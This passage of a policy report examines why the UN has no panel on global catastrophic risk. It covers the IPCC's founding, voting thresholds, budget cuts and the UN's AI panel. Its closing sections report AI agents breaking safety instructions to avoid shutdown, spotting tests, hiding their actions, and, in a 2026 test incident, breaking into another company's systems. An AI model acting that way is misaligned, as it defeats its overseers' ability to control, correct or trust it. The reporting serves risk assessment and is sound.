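In Washington, the Department of Energy objected to using the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not written it. The department had been running its own assessment and competing with the Villach group for scientists, and Agrawala suspects that resentment played a part. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and feared expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first. An "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science suited them all because it would involve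 officials, put off any decision, and make an eventual treaty easier by bringing more countries in.

In 1987 the WMO's Executive Council asked its Secretary-General to set up such a mechanism with UNEP, whose governing body welcomed the plan. American agencies drafted the design, but the US government never formally submitted a proposal, partly because its own representative at the WMO resisted the idea. The WMO took the lead instead, agreed a version with UNEP, and on 25 March 1988 asked its member governments whether they wanted to join. Another reason the Americans preferred a panel run by both agencies was that Tolba had alienated some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and they did not want him to run climate policy alone. He still influenced the panel, which adopted his plan for three working groups when it first met in November 1988.

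Historians mostly agree that Washington wanted control. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks it particularly wanted control over any decision on government action. The United States chaired the working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that nothing more was urgently needed. Weart (2013), in *Creating the IPCC*, emphasises the Reagan administration's fear that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those at a Toronto conference in June 1988. That conference cannot have been the cause, because the WMO's resolution came a year earlier, but the Villach workshop had already given Washington the same reason to worry.

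No state tabled a General Assembly resolution to found the IPCC. Malta introduced a draft resolution there a few weeks before the panel's first meeting, asking the panel to consider policy responses and elements of a treaty as well, but by then the founders had made most of the decisions. They had the support of two agencies whose mandates fitted the subject, and of a powerful government that preferred a panel of officials to independent scientists. A panel on global catastrophic risk has had neither kind of support. Academics publish many warnings about catastrophic risk, but no UN-backed group of them has pressed for a treaty that would cost a great power as much as restructuring its energy supply. No government has therefore had a reason to bring the subject under its control.

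Agrawala's account of why governments did not sign a climate treaty in 1985 supports this reading. He thinks the evidence on climate change was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone was when governments signed the ozone convention. But influential governments had already formed a coalition for an ozone treaty, and no such coalition existed for a climate treaty. Reluctant governments could agree to a panel instead.

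### How many states could block a finding

Hughes explains that the IPCC approves its summaries by consensus, so all strongly held objections have to be accommodated. Members who cannot agree may have their differing views recorded. The panel Bressler and Alstott propose would need 90% of its delegates to approve a finding. If all 193 UN members voted, 174 would have to agree, so 20 refusals would defeat a finding. The nine states with nuclear weapons could not do this alone, because the other 184 states make up 95% of the members.

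They would need eleven more states to join them, or fewer if some delegates did not vote. A finding fails when more than a tenth of the votes are refusals. If 168 states voted, as many as voted or abstained on the nuclear-war panel in the Assembly, 17 refusals would block a finding. If 89 or fewer voted, nine would be enough. The proposal would not count late votes on which topics to study. If the same rule applied to final texts, small delegations that missed a deadline would make it easier to block a finding.

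The nuclear powers would easily find allies, since 20 NATO members abstained in December 2024. Under the proposal, delegates could vote only yes or no. If all 29 abstainers had voted no, 136 of 168 states, or 81%, would have approved, which is less than the 90% the proposal requires. Support that was easily enough to found a panel in the General Assembly might therefore not be enough to approve a single line of the proposed panel's summary. The 90% rule also applies to the choice of topics, so 20 governments could keep nuclear war off the programme.

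A rule that let the panel adopt text without consensus would make it more useful to states without nuclear weapons, because a handful of governments could not veto a sentence on how many people a nuclear war would starve. It would also make the panel harder for the nuclear powers to accept, because they would share responsibility for a text they could not control. They could decline to join, pay or supply information. The panel could still assess nuclear war without them by reviewing published research, but its recommendations about arsenals would be addressed to governments that had already rejected them.

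This does little to explain why the panel has no sponsor. The Assembly can create a panel by majority vote, so a sponsor does not need the nuclear powers' consent. The 90% rule was only a proposal, which a sponsor could have changed.

### The agricultural assessment

When a large majority approves findings that important states dislike, those states may withhold full approval, as happened with the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD). Fifty-eight countries approved the executive summary of its final synthesis, but the United States, Canada and Australia "did not fully approve" it, according to IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*. The three did not fully approve the global report either. People often say they rejected the reports, which is stronger than the official record.

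In IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, Australia called the work timely and important, but said it could not agree with all of the assertions and options in the report, which it would treat as a useful contribution. Canada also began by recognising the authors' significant work.

Fifty-eight of 61 is 95%, so the summary would have passed Bressler and Alstott's test. But the three dissenters were among the world's largest exporters of farm goods, and the findings called their policies into question. A panel on catastrophic risk could face the same problem over nuclear weapons if 95% of governments endorsed a text but the nuclear powers did not.

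It is less clear that the case explains why nobody has sponsored a general panel. The three governments objected at the end, after years of work, and objecting had few consequences for them. *The politics of global assessments* (Scoones 2009) describes the assessment as an ambitious attempt to encourage debate, and by that standard a few reservations were not a disaster. The experience does not seem to have frightened governments away from scientific panels, since they agreed to the biodiversity platform, IPBES, only four years later.

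### Little demand from advocates

Even people who worry about catastrophes disagree about whether a panel would help. In the online discussion of Bressler and Alstott's proposal, a critic argued that a body like the IPCC could make catastrophic risk as divisive as climate policy. The critic thought the IPCC had failed to change the course of climate action even though it developed when governments were keen to cooperate, and that rivalry between countries and populist hostility to international institutions had since increased. Voters who resent experts and global elites would be less likely to accept difficult measures, such as limits on AI, if an international panel of experts recommended them, so the critic preferred to present such measures as each country's own policy.

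Bressler replied that national and international assessments support each other, and that some of the same people work on both the IPCC's reports and the American National Climate Assessment. He did not think the IPCC had caused the division over climate. He thought it had established basic findings that opponents of climate action find hard to dispute, and he often heard such people stress that they accepted those findings. The critic answered that the problem was what a panel like the IPCC represents, whatever it does. A later comment cited IPBES as a recent panel that had not polarised its subject. The critic objected that hardly anyone in the United States cares about biodiversity as a national issue, so there was nothing to polarise.

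Bressler is probably right about the past, since climate policy threatened large industries that would have fought it with or without the IPCC. But the critic was making a forecast, and the IPCC's history is weak evidence about a panel founded now. IPBES is not much better evidence, because AI and pandemics already matter far more in American politics than biodiversity does. American withdrawals from international bodies have made the critic's forecast look stronger. Still, polarisation in one country would do more to reduce a panel's influence than to prevent its creation; the Assembly, for example, created the nuclear-war panel without an American vote.

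How advocates asked for support matters more for sponsorship. Zia Mian, a Princeton University physicist and one of the most active supporters of a new UN study of nuclear war, published his case in First Committee Monitor, which analyses the committee's work, on 4 October 2024, eleven days before the draft was submitted. Inter Press Service's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists in its references a second article, published in Scientific American on 28 October, four days before the committee voted. Former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon also called on all countries to support the resolution.

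Bressler and Alstott published their design in conference proceedings and discussed it on an online forum, where few diplomats would come across it. The Millennium Project approached the missions in New York, but it was asking for an office rather than a panel. Carpenter's research on agenda vetting suggests that one large organisation could have helped the idea a great deal by adopting it, but none has.

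### Four interested governments

Finland, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have all shown interest in catastrophic risks or in panels on single hazards.

Finland came closest to taking up global catastrophic risk as a whole when it paid for the 2017 report on existential risk. When the General Assembly voted on the nuclear-war panel in 2024, Finland abstained. It had joined NATO the year before, and most of the alliance's members abstained too.

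New Zealand and Ireland led the work on nuclear war. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson had urged member states in 2020 to raise existential risks at the UN, so the broader idea was available to the New Zealand government. It chose nuclear war, the one hazard on which it already had a well-known policy.

Switzerland has the strongest record as a sponsor. It asked for expert work on solar geoengineering, asked again after a defeat, and was one of the 20 original sponsors of the nuclear-war panel. But each request concerned a single hazard.

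The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and British universities produce much of the research on catastrophic risk. But the UK voted against the nuclear-war panel. A government can worry about AI and still not want scientists to assess its own weapons, and a general panel would cover both.

Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States were interested in catastrophic risk, and the United States has a law on it, but none of them sponsored a panel. New Zealand and Switzerland sponsored panels on the hazards they already worked on. None of the five was both interested in the whole category and willing to ask other governments for a panel on it.

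### Cause or description

The lack of a state sponsor explains why the Assembly has not created a panel only if a sponsor would probably have changed the outcome and there is a reason none came forward. Otherwise, citing it comes close to repeating that there is no panel.

A modest version of the panel would probably have been created if it had had a sponsor. Suppose that in October 2024 New Zealand had also submitted a draft for 21 unpaid experts to report on all global catastrophic risks within three years. The nuclear powers would have disliked it, but they could not have stopped it, since they failed to stop a panel devoted entirely to their weapons. Delegations worried about duplication could have addressed it as they did in the nuclear resolution, which calls on ten named bodies, including the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help the panel. Some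 of the nuclear resolution's 136 supporters cared only about disarmament and might not have voted for anything broader, but the draft could have lost dozens of them and still won a majority.

A sponsor would have been much less certain to succeed with the panel that Bressler and Alstott designed, because states would have had to agree on an assembly of delegates, voting rules, staff and a budget, and such talks can fail or drag on for years.

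The nuclear case also shows that a proposal can go without sponsors for a long time even when it faces no insurmountable obstacle. The UN published a study of nuclear war in each of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, then none for 36 years, although the issue had campaigners, scientists and sympathetic governments throughout. In 2024 two governments asked for a new study, citing the renewed danger of nuclear war and advances in climate modelling, and they had a panel by the end of the year. The general panel may likewise face no insurmountable obstacle, but it has never had such campaigners in New York.

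The lack of a sponsor is therefore a real cause of the panel's absence, but it has causes of its own. A panel offered governments little help with policies they already had, and several potential sponsors were allies of nuclear powers. Most importantly, advocates seem to have asked almost no government to propose a general panel. It is still unknown how much each reason matters, but finding out would take fairly little effort. Somebody could take a two-page draft to the missions of Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and a dozen other states. If one of them agreed, the main obstacle would turn out to have been that nobody had asked. If they all declined, their reasons would be better evidence than any now available.

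## UN budget cuts and resistance to new bodies

A country's UN mission that received a draft proposal for a panel in 2026 could decline it on the grounds that the UN is short of cash and its own leadership complains that governments give it too many tasks. Explanations for the missing panel usually mention both facts together, but they would affect a government's decision differently. A government that worries only about money should accept a panel if a donor offers to pay for it. A government with reform fatigue, meaning that it no longer wants to negotiate new UN bodies after many rounds of reform, would reject the panel even with that funding.

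### Unpaid dues

The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, 7% less than in 2025, according to The Statesman's *UN faces "imminent financial collapse" as dues pile up*. The cash shortage is much larger than that cut. At the end of 2025, member states owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, which Donlon (2026) says was more than double the amount owed a year earlier.

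On 28 January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told every member state in a letter that the UN could run out of cash by July. Massoud (2026), in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, quotes him calling the situation "categorically different" from earlier periods of late payment, because some members had decided not to pay. Guterres asked members either to pay in full and on time or to rewrite the UN's financial rules. The UN was still operating in September, when the General Assembly met as usual.

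The United States owes most of the unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget, although press accounts differ on the amount. An Associated Press report in Shepparton News put the American debt at $2.196 billion, plus another $767 million for 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the $2.2 billion already includes 2026. The Inquirer is almost certainly right, because all members together owed only $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Without the $767 million, the United States owed about $1.43 billion, or nine-tenths of that total.

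The rule that Guterres wanted to change makes the shortage worse because it requires the UN to credit members for unspent budget, even if the UN never received the money. If the Assembly approves spending of $100 but members pay only $80, and the UN spends that $80, it must still take $20 off members' later dues. Every year of late payment therefore reduces what the UN can collect afterwards.

UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, has relied on the regular budget for decades, and a place in that budget used to be the safest arrangement a new panel could hope for. It is less secure now because the UN may not have the money the General Assembly approves.

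### What a panel would cost

The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, all from voluntary contributions, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. That is twice the figure Bressler and Alstott used as a guide for their panel, but only 0.26% of the UN's regular budget for 2026. The panel on the effects of nuclear war is estimated to cost $300,000 over three years, or about 0.003% of that budget each year.

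The IPCC figure leaves out the unpaid work of its authors and the staff that host governments pay for. Bressler and Alstott's panel would rely on the same kinds of help.

Delegates on the Assembly's budget committee weigh a new panel against the jobs and programmes they have to cut that week, not against the whole $3.45 billion budget, beside which almost anything looks affordable. If a UN job costs about $150,000 a year, $9 million would pay for sixty. A government whose nationals hold some of those jobs, or whose region depends on the programmes, could reasonably object to the panel. It would have little reason to object to the nuclear-war panel, which costs less than one job.

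Lack of money could therefore plausibly justify refusing a panel as big as the IPCC, but it is a poor reason to refuse a small one. A sponsor who expected objections to the cost could have proposed a cheaper panel, as Ireland and New Zealand did.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register published the order as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum lists the IPCC and the biodiversity platform IPBES among 35 "non-United Nations" organizations, although two UN agencies founded the IPCC. The other 31 are UN entities, including the climate convention and the UN University. For these, withdrawal means that agencies stop participating in or funding them as far as American law permits.

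Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the bodies on the list were redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2026). The charge of redundancy is the most relevant to a general panel, because its critics would make the same one. But redundancy cannot be why the IPCC is on the list, because no other body does its work. The administration's opposition to climate policy explains that choice much better.

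The list omits UNSCEAR and the panels on nuclear war, AI and chemicals. Their omission doesn't show that the administration approves of them. In some cases the United States may have had little to withdraw from, and according to the memorandum, the review of other bodies continues. Still, the IPCC and IPBES both deal with the environment, which suggests that the administration objected more to the subject than to the type of institution.

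The withdrawal removes what was, at least on paper, a natural sponsor for a general panel, because the United States is the only country known to have a law on global catastrophic risk. The United States is also the largest payer. Its $767 million assessment is 22% of the 2026 UN budget, so its share of a $9 million panel funded from dues would be about $2 million a year, roughly the sum the IPCC has just lost.

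### The IPCC's trust fund

The United States gave the IPCC an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden and has given nothing under President Trump, according to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific*. The IPCC's trust fund, which pays mainly for people from poorer countries to attend its meetings, has lost about 30% of its value in recent years.

The Lowy Institute blames the American decision for all of that loss, but the IPCC's accounts suggest a wider problem. The IPCC secretariat (2026) reported to member governments that the fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, which reduced its cash from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. The missing American money, about 1.4 million francs at 2025 exchange rates, would have covered a little under half of the shortfall. Spending had already exceeded contributions in 2024, before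 Trump returned to office.

The secretariat then worked out what would happen if contributions stayed at 3.8 million francs a year, under three levels of spending:

| Spending level | What changes | Total spending, 2026–2029 (francs) | Cash left (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Nothing: meetings in person, reports in several languages | 32.9 million | None by the end of 2028 |
| Significant cuts | Many meetings online from 2027; translators work only on summaries and glossaries | 26.2 million | 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
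| Severe cuts | All meetings online from 2027; no translation, editing or printing | 17.4 million | 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

Under business as usual, the fund starts 2026 with 14.7 million francs and receives 3.8 million a year. It spends 8.8 million in 2026, which leaves 9.7 million. Spending of 9.8 million in 2027 reduces the balance to 3.7 million, and spending of 7.6 million in 2028 takes it just below zero, before the IPCC's current cycle of reports ends in 2029. The secretariat wants to keep 5 million in reserve to pay for an orderly closure, and the fund would fall below that level in the second half of 2027.

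Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, was calmer about this than his secretariat, telling Inside Climate News, "This is not big money." In the same article, Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has studied the IPCC for years, said five or six countries could replace the lost $2 million by giving less than half a million dollars each. According to the Lowy Institute, none had done so at the time it wrote. Around the time of the mid-2026 climate talks in Bonn, an IPCC representative said the panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

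The IPCC's funding shortfall is the best evidence that money would be an obstacle to a general panel. Rich countries could easily afford the sums involved, and many say they value the IPCC, but each seems to have waited for the others to pay. If the IPCC, the most famous scientific panel in the world, cannot raise $2 million, a new panel with no reputation and no treaty to serve would struggle to raise $9 million.

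But part of the IPCC's trouble is political. Its member governments have failed six times to agree on when to publish the current cycle's three main reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three by 2028, in time for the UN's next review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a faster schedule would leave too little time for review and wide participation (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

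The IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa ended with neither a timetable nor a budget, which left the panel in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis". According to Carbon Brief, Saudi Arabia had warned in March that governments might not approve the budget if they put off deciding the timetable. Governments met again online in December, agreed on a budget for 2027 and deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore the following March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the IPCC's working group on climate science, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading", because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". The budget only authorizes spending, and the contributions still have to arrive.

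Disputes add to a panel's costs because contentious meetings may need late nights or extra days, according to observers cited in IISD's *Amid financial pressures, IPCC unable to find common ground on AR7 timeline* (2026). A panel on global catastrophic risk that worked by consensus would also let any member hold up the budget, and its subjects would include nuclear weapons. Governments that attended the IPCC's last few sessions know this, and a finance ministry may worry less about the first year's bill than about decades of membership in a similar body.

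### The review of mandates

In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme named after the organisation's eightieth anniversary. It covers savings in how the UN runs, a review of the mandates governments have given it, and possible mergers of agencies and departments.

Guterres's staff counted more than 3,600 separate mandates for the UN Secretariat alone. He told governments that summer that the UN system supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies in 2024, and that the Secretariat produced 1,100 reports, a fifth more than in 1990. One report in five had fewer than a thousand downloads.

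The review's account of duplication focuses on how governments write resolutions. Different UN bodies take up the same subject and pass texts that largely repeat earlier ones, and several offices then carry out overlapping tasks. Most mandates have no expiry or review date, so they accumulate. Guterres wanted governments to write shorter resolutions, check what already exists before adding to it, and ask for fewer reports. He did not propose abolishing any mandates, since only governments can do that.

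A general panel is especially open to this criticism. About ten UN bodies already handle parts of its subject, and it would produce more long reports in a system whose Secretary-General complains that too few people read the existing ones. Its defenders could reply that it would pull together scattered work, which is a goal of UN80. That reply would be stronger if they offered to end something, such as one of the existing surveys of global risk, but Bressler and Alstott's design only adds to what exists.

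Fatigue of this kind probably does not prevent new bodies. Governments went through much the same exercise after a 2005 summit at which world leaders asked for a review of old mandates. The Secretariat counted some 9,000 of them the next year, but the talks petered out after governments had agreed to discard very few. Within a few years the same governments founded IPBES. They find it hard to end a mandate and fairly easy to add one because each has a constituency. Diplomats in New York seem sincere in their complaints, but they have been complaining for two decades while adding mandates.

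### From the Emergency Platform to the Pact for the Future

The "Emergency Platform" that Guterres proposed in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021 is a better test of fatigue, because it was broad and cheap. The platform, clearly inspired by COVID-19, would start automatically in any sufficiently large global crisis, whatever the cause. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others who could help, and would close when the crisis was over.

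In a policy brief of March 2023, he proposed that the platform deal with "complex global shocks", meaning events that severely disrupt a large share of countries and people and spread from one sector to others. His examples included extreme climate events, pandemics, the release of a dangerous biological agent, a collapse of digital networks, an event in outer space and unforeseen shocks. These are close to the hazards a general panel would cover. He asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform, and stressed that it would not be a permanent body.

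The proposed platform needed hardly any money but met strong resistance. Many of the doubts came from developing countries. Their delegates asked who would decide that a shock had begun, and worried that a Secretary-General with this authority could intervene in a country's affairs without its consent. Another concern was that the platform would encroach on the role of the Security Council, or of agencies such as the World Health Organization that already have emergency powers. Governments were reluctant to hand over a decision before they knew what the crisis would be.

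Member states settled the matter in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted at a summit in New York on 22 September 2024. The final text drops the name "Emergency Platform". The Secretary-General is to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks under three conditions, each of which addresses one of the objections: he must stay within his existing authority, consult member states, and avoid duplicating the work of bodies that already respond to emergencies.

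Concern about sovereignty extended beyond the platform. On the day the Pact was adopted, Russia and a few allies proposed an amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Most developing countries voted with the majority, so their doubts about the platform did not make them hostile to the Pact as a whole.

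The outcome is less discouraging for a general panel than it looks, because most of the resistance was to the platform's authority. A panel that reviews published research would have no authority to take decisions away from governments. The objection about duplication would still apply, but states have overcome it for other panels by writing cooperation with existing agencies into the mandate.

The surviving text is also surprisingly favorable to the panel's subject. Its opening paragraphs say that the world faces rising "catastrophic and existential risks", and governments kept Guterres's approach of defining a shock by its effects rather than its cause. UN members have therefore accepted, on paper, a category that covers different kinds of hazard. However, they set one limit that would matter a great deal to a general panel. Armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock,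 though it can have consequences of that kind.

The governments that adopted the Pact for the Future did not ask anyone to assess global catastrophic risks together. Fatigue with new bodies does not explain this, because an annex to the Pact called for a scientific panel on AI. Nobody seems to have proposed a general panel during the negotiations, which lasted most of a year and took in ideas from governments and campaigners. Those negotiations were probably the best opportunity that advocates of a general panel have had.

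### The chemicals panel

The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution is the strongest evidence against the budget explanation, because governments founded it in June 2025, while UN departments were drawing up lists of jobs to cut.

Governments took more than three years to create a panel on pollution. The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 to establish one and set up a working group, open to all states, to design it by the end of 2024. The group first met in October 2022. Delegates agreed early on the general purpose, which was to do for pollution what the IPCC does for climate and IPBES for biodiversity. They then spent most of their time arguing about the institution, including how it should make decisions, how to deal with experts who have ties to the chemical industry, and how much it should do to build scientific capacity in poorer countries.

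The negotiations were due to conclude in Geneva in June 2024, but that session ended without agreement. Delegates resumed a year later in Punta del Este, Uruguay, and an intergovernmental meeting held directly afterwards established the panel. Governments left some of its working rules to the first plenary, in Geneva in February 2026.

Like IPBES, the panel is supported by UNEP and depends on voluntary contributions to a trust fund. Founding it therefore added almost nothing to the UN's regular budget, which is probably why the cash crisis did not stop it. But it has to look for donors while the IPCC is asking many of the same governments for more money. A panel that begins under these conditions can formally exist for years before it publishes much.

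A general panel on global catastrophic risk would lack several advantages that helped states create the panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Treaties on hazardous waste, pesticides and persistent pollutants already had secretariats and meetings that could use that panel's findings. UNEP was willing to host it. Environment ministries had dealt with the subject for decades and had staff who could attend repeated rounds of talks. States still needed three years to design a panel on a subject that most of them already regulate, so a panel with an assembly of delegates and a mandate that runs from asteroids to AI could take longer.

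The chemicals panel is also a slightly weaker test than its 2025 date suggests, because governments committed to it in 2022, well before the worst of the crisis. The commitment to an AI panel and the request for a panel on antimicrobial resistance both date from September 2024. States agreed to the nuclear-war panel in December 2024, three months before UN80 began. The ideas for all these panels predate the cuts, so it remains possible that governments have since stopped agreeing to new ones.

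### Before the cuts

UN budget cuts may have increased resistance to new bodies, but they came too late to explain most of the panel's absence. Oxford researchers were discussing institutions for existential risk with Finnish officials in 2017, and the Millennium Project wrote to Guterres in 2021, but nobody asked for a general panel in those years either. Money was already tight, since some UN members have always paid late and contributions to the IPCC had fallen by 2017, though Guterres regards the present shortage as far worse.

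Cost could still have mattered in ways that are hard to detect, for example if a diplomat liked the idea but dropped it after guessing the price. But Bressler and Alstott, the advocates who considered the price, thought it would be low, and the governments that rejected other panels on grounds of cost had stronger reasons for refusing. Britain mentioned money when it voted against a nuclear-war panel that would cost about $100,000 a year, but a nuclear power is unlikely to have cast that vote to save its share of the bill.

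The budget argument is more useful for forecasting than for explaining the past. A sponsor proposing a panel in 2027 would face an American government that has left the IPCC and a Secretariat that wants fewer mandates, and the new Secretary-General who succeeds Guterres that January will inherit the arrears. To have any chance, a draft resolution would probably have to name a donor, set an end date and ask for a single report, which is close to what Ireland and New Zealand asked for in 2024. Such a resolution would not create the standing panel of states that Bressler and Alstott designed.

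## The United Nations panel on AI and the shift of attention since 2023

The General Assembly founded a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, about two years after researchers began to press for one, despite tight budgets and tired diplomats. According to the displacement explanation, this success is why there is no general panel, because AI took attention, money or political will that the broader idea would otherwise have had. That can be true only if the broader idea had some support and lost it to AI after 2023.

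### Two years from proposal to resolution

France and Canada announced an international panel on AI in 2018, but it became an initiative under the OECD. The idea came back in July 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, in a paper by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues from universities and other AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compared four kinds of body that governments could create. One was a commission of experts, similar to the IPCC, that would set out where scientists agree about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has had a leading part in most of what followed.

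In November 2023 the governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a scientific report on AI, with Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the report's advisory panel, so more than 160 UN members had no nominee of their own.

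Guterres began a separate process in 2023 by convening a temporary advisory body on AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, this body finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments accepted both proposals that September in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. Because the Compact was part of a package that all states were already negotiating, no single state had to persuade the Assembly to take up the subject.

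Spain and Costa Rica then co-facilitated the talks on the panel's design. Governments had already agreed to hold these talks, so the two countries had an easier task than a sponsor that has to start a negotiation. The talks ended in August 2025 with the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

In the second draft, from June 2025, the UN General Assembly's negotiators only recalled that the Compact concerns the non-military domain. By the fourth draft, dated 17 July, they had limited the panel's own activities to that domain, and the final resolution does the same. The panel therefore cannot examine how AI might mislead the officers who control nuclear weapons. This limit probably made it easier for military powers to accept the panel. Supporters of a general panel could hardly offer the same concession,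 because nuclear war would be among the main hazards it covered.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its official record. The United States could have demanded a vote and opposed the resolution, but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

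### The vote on the members

The United States took a harder line when the Assembly chose the panel's members. The UN invited applications from anyone qualified and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining, so 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

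The American delegate had asked for the vote. She called the panel and the global dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition, although the panel has no power to regulate. The list of panel members she voted against included two Americans, the most the rules allow for any nationality.

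Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who the Ukrainian delegate said had close links to Russian state institutions. Britain urged the new members to agree on rules for using evidence and settling disagreements, and to publish them. Governments cannot edit what an independent panel writes, so they have reason to argue about who sits on it, whereas on the panel of states that Bressler and Alstott proposed, they would argue about the wording.

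### A mandate without a budget

The Assembly asked the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and for shorter briefs on particular topics when the panel thinks them necessary. The members review existing research and do none of their own. They present the annual report at the global dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and others, and may answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

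The resolution gave the panel no budget. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided they did so publicly. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by eBay's founder. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The report also names 21 UN staff who supported the panel. Nine of them, including two who worked on fundraising and logistics, work for the UN's office for digital technologies. The other twelve came from six other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office.

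The panel is also less secure than UNSCEAR. In 2027 the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, and the resolution allows it to decide then whether the panel should continue.

### The panel on catastrophe and loss of control

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Its members warn in the executive summary that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

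The members describe two main ways this could happen. In one, AI gives novices abilities that only experts used to have, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology. They say that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand how large this risk is and what conditions would turn it into a deliberate pandemic. In the other, people lose control of AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and in laboratory tests some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good test results may not show how they behave in use.

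The report also explains why the risk might grow. In one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on work that takes up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The members treat these results as a minimum because systems have improved since. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make the systems harder to control. The executive summary gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

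Only a small part of the report concerns catastrophe. Loss of control is one of nine points in its discussion of AI agents, and the members devote much more space to deepfakes, jobs, children's safety and the languages that AI serves badly. Yet they also note that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, a problem that applies to almost every hazard a general panel would cover. Bengio gave a stronger warning in a statement that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released with the report, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

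On 21 September 2026, the panel published an unedited version of its first thematic brief, which is about an incident that summer. During tests at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that the incident met three conditions for losing control that researchers had long warned about: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to.

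The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's simplest lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its more serious worry is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not take uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. Within about two months, they separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems. An intergovernmental panel that needed governments to approve each line could hardly have worked that fast.

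### Attention

If AI prevented the creation of a general panel by taking up officials' attention, interest in catastrophic risk as a whole and in panels on other subjects should have faded after 2023.

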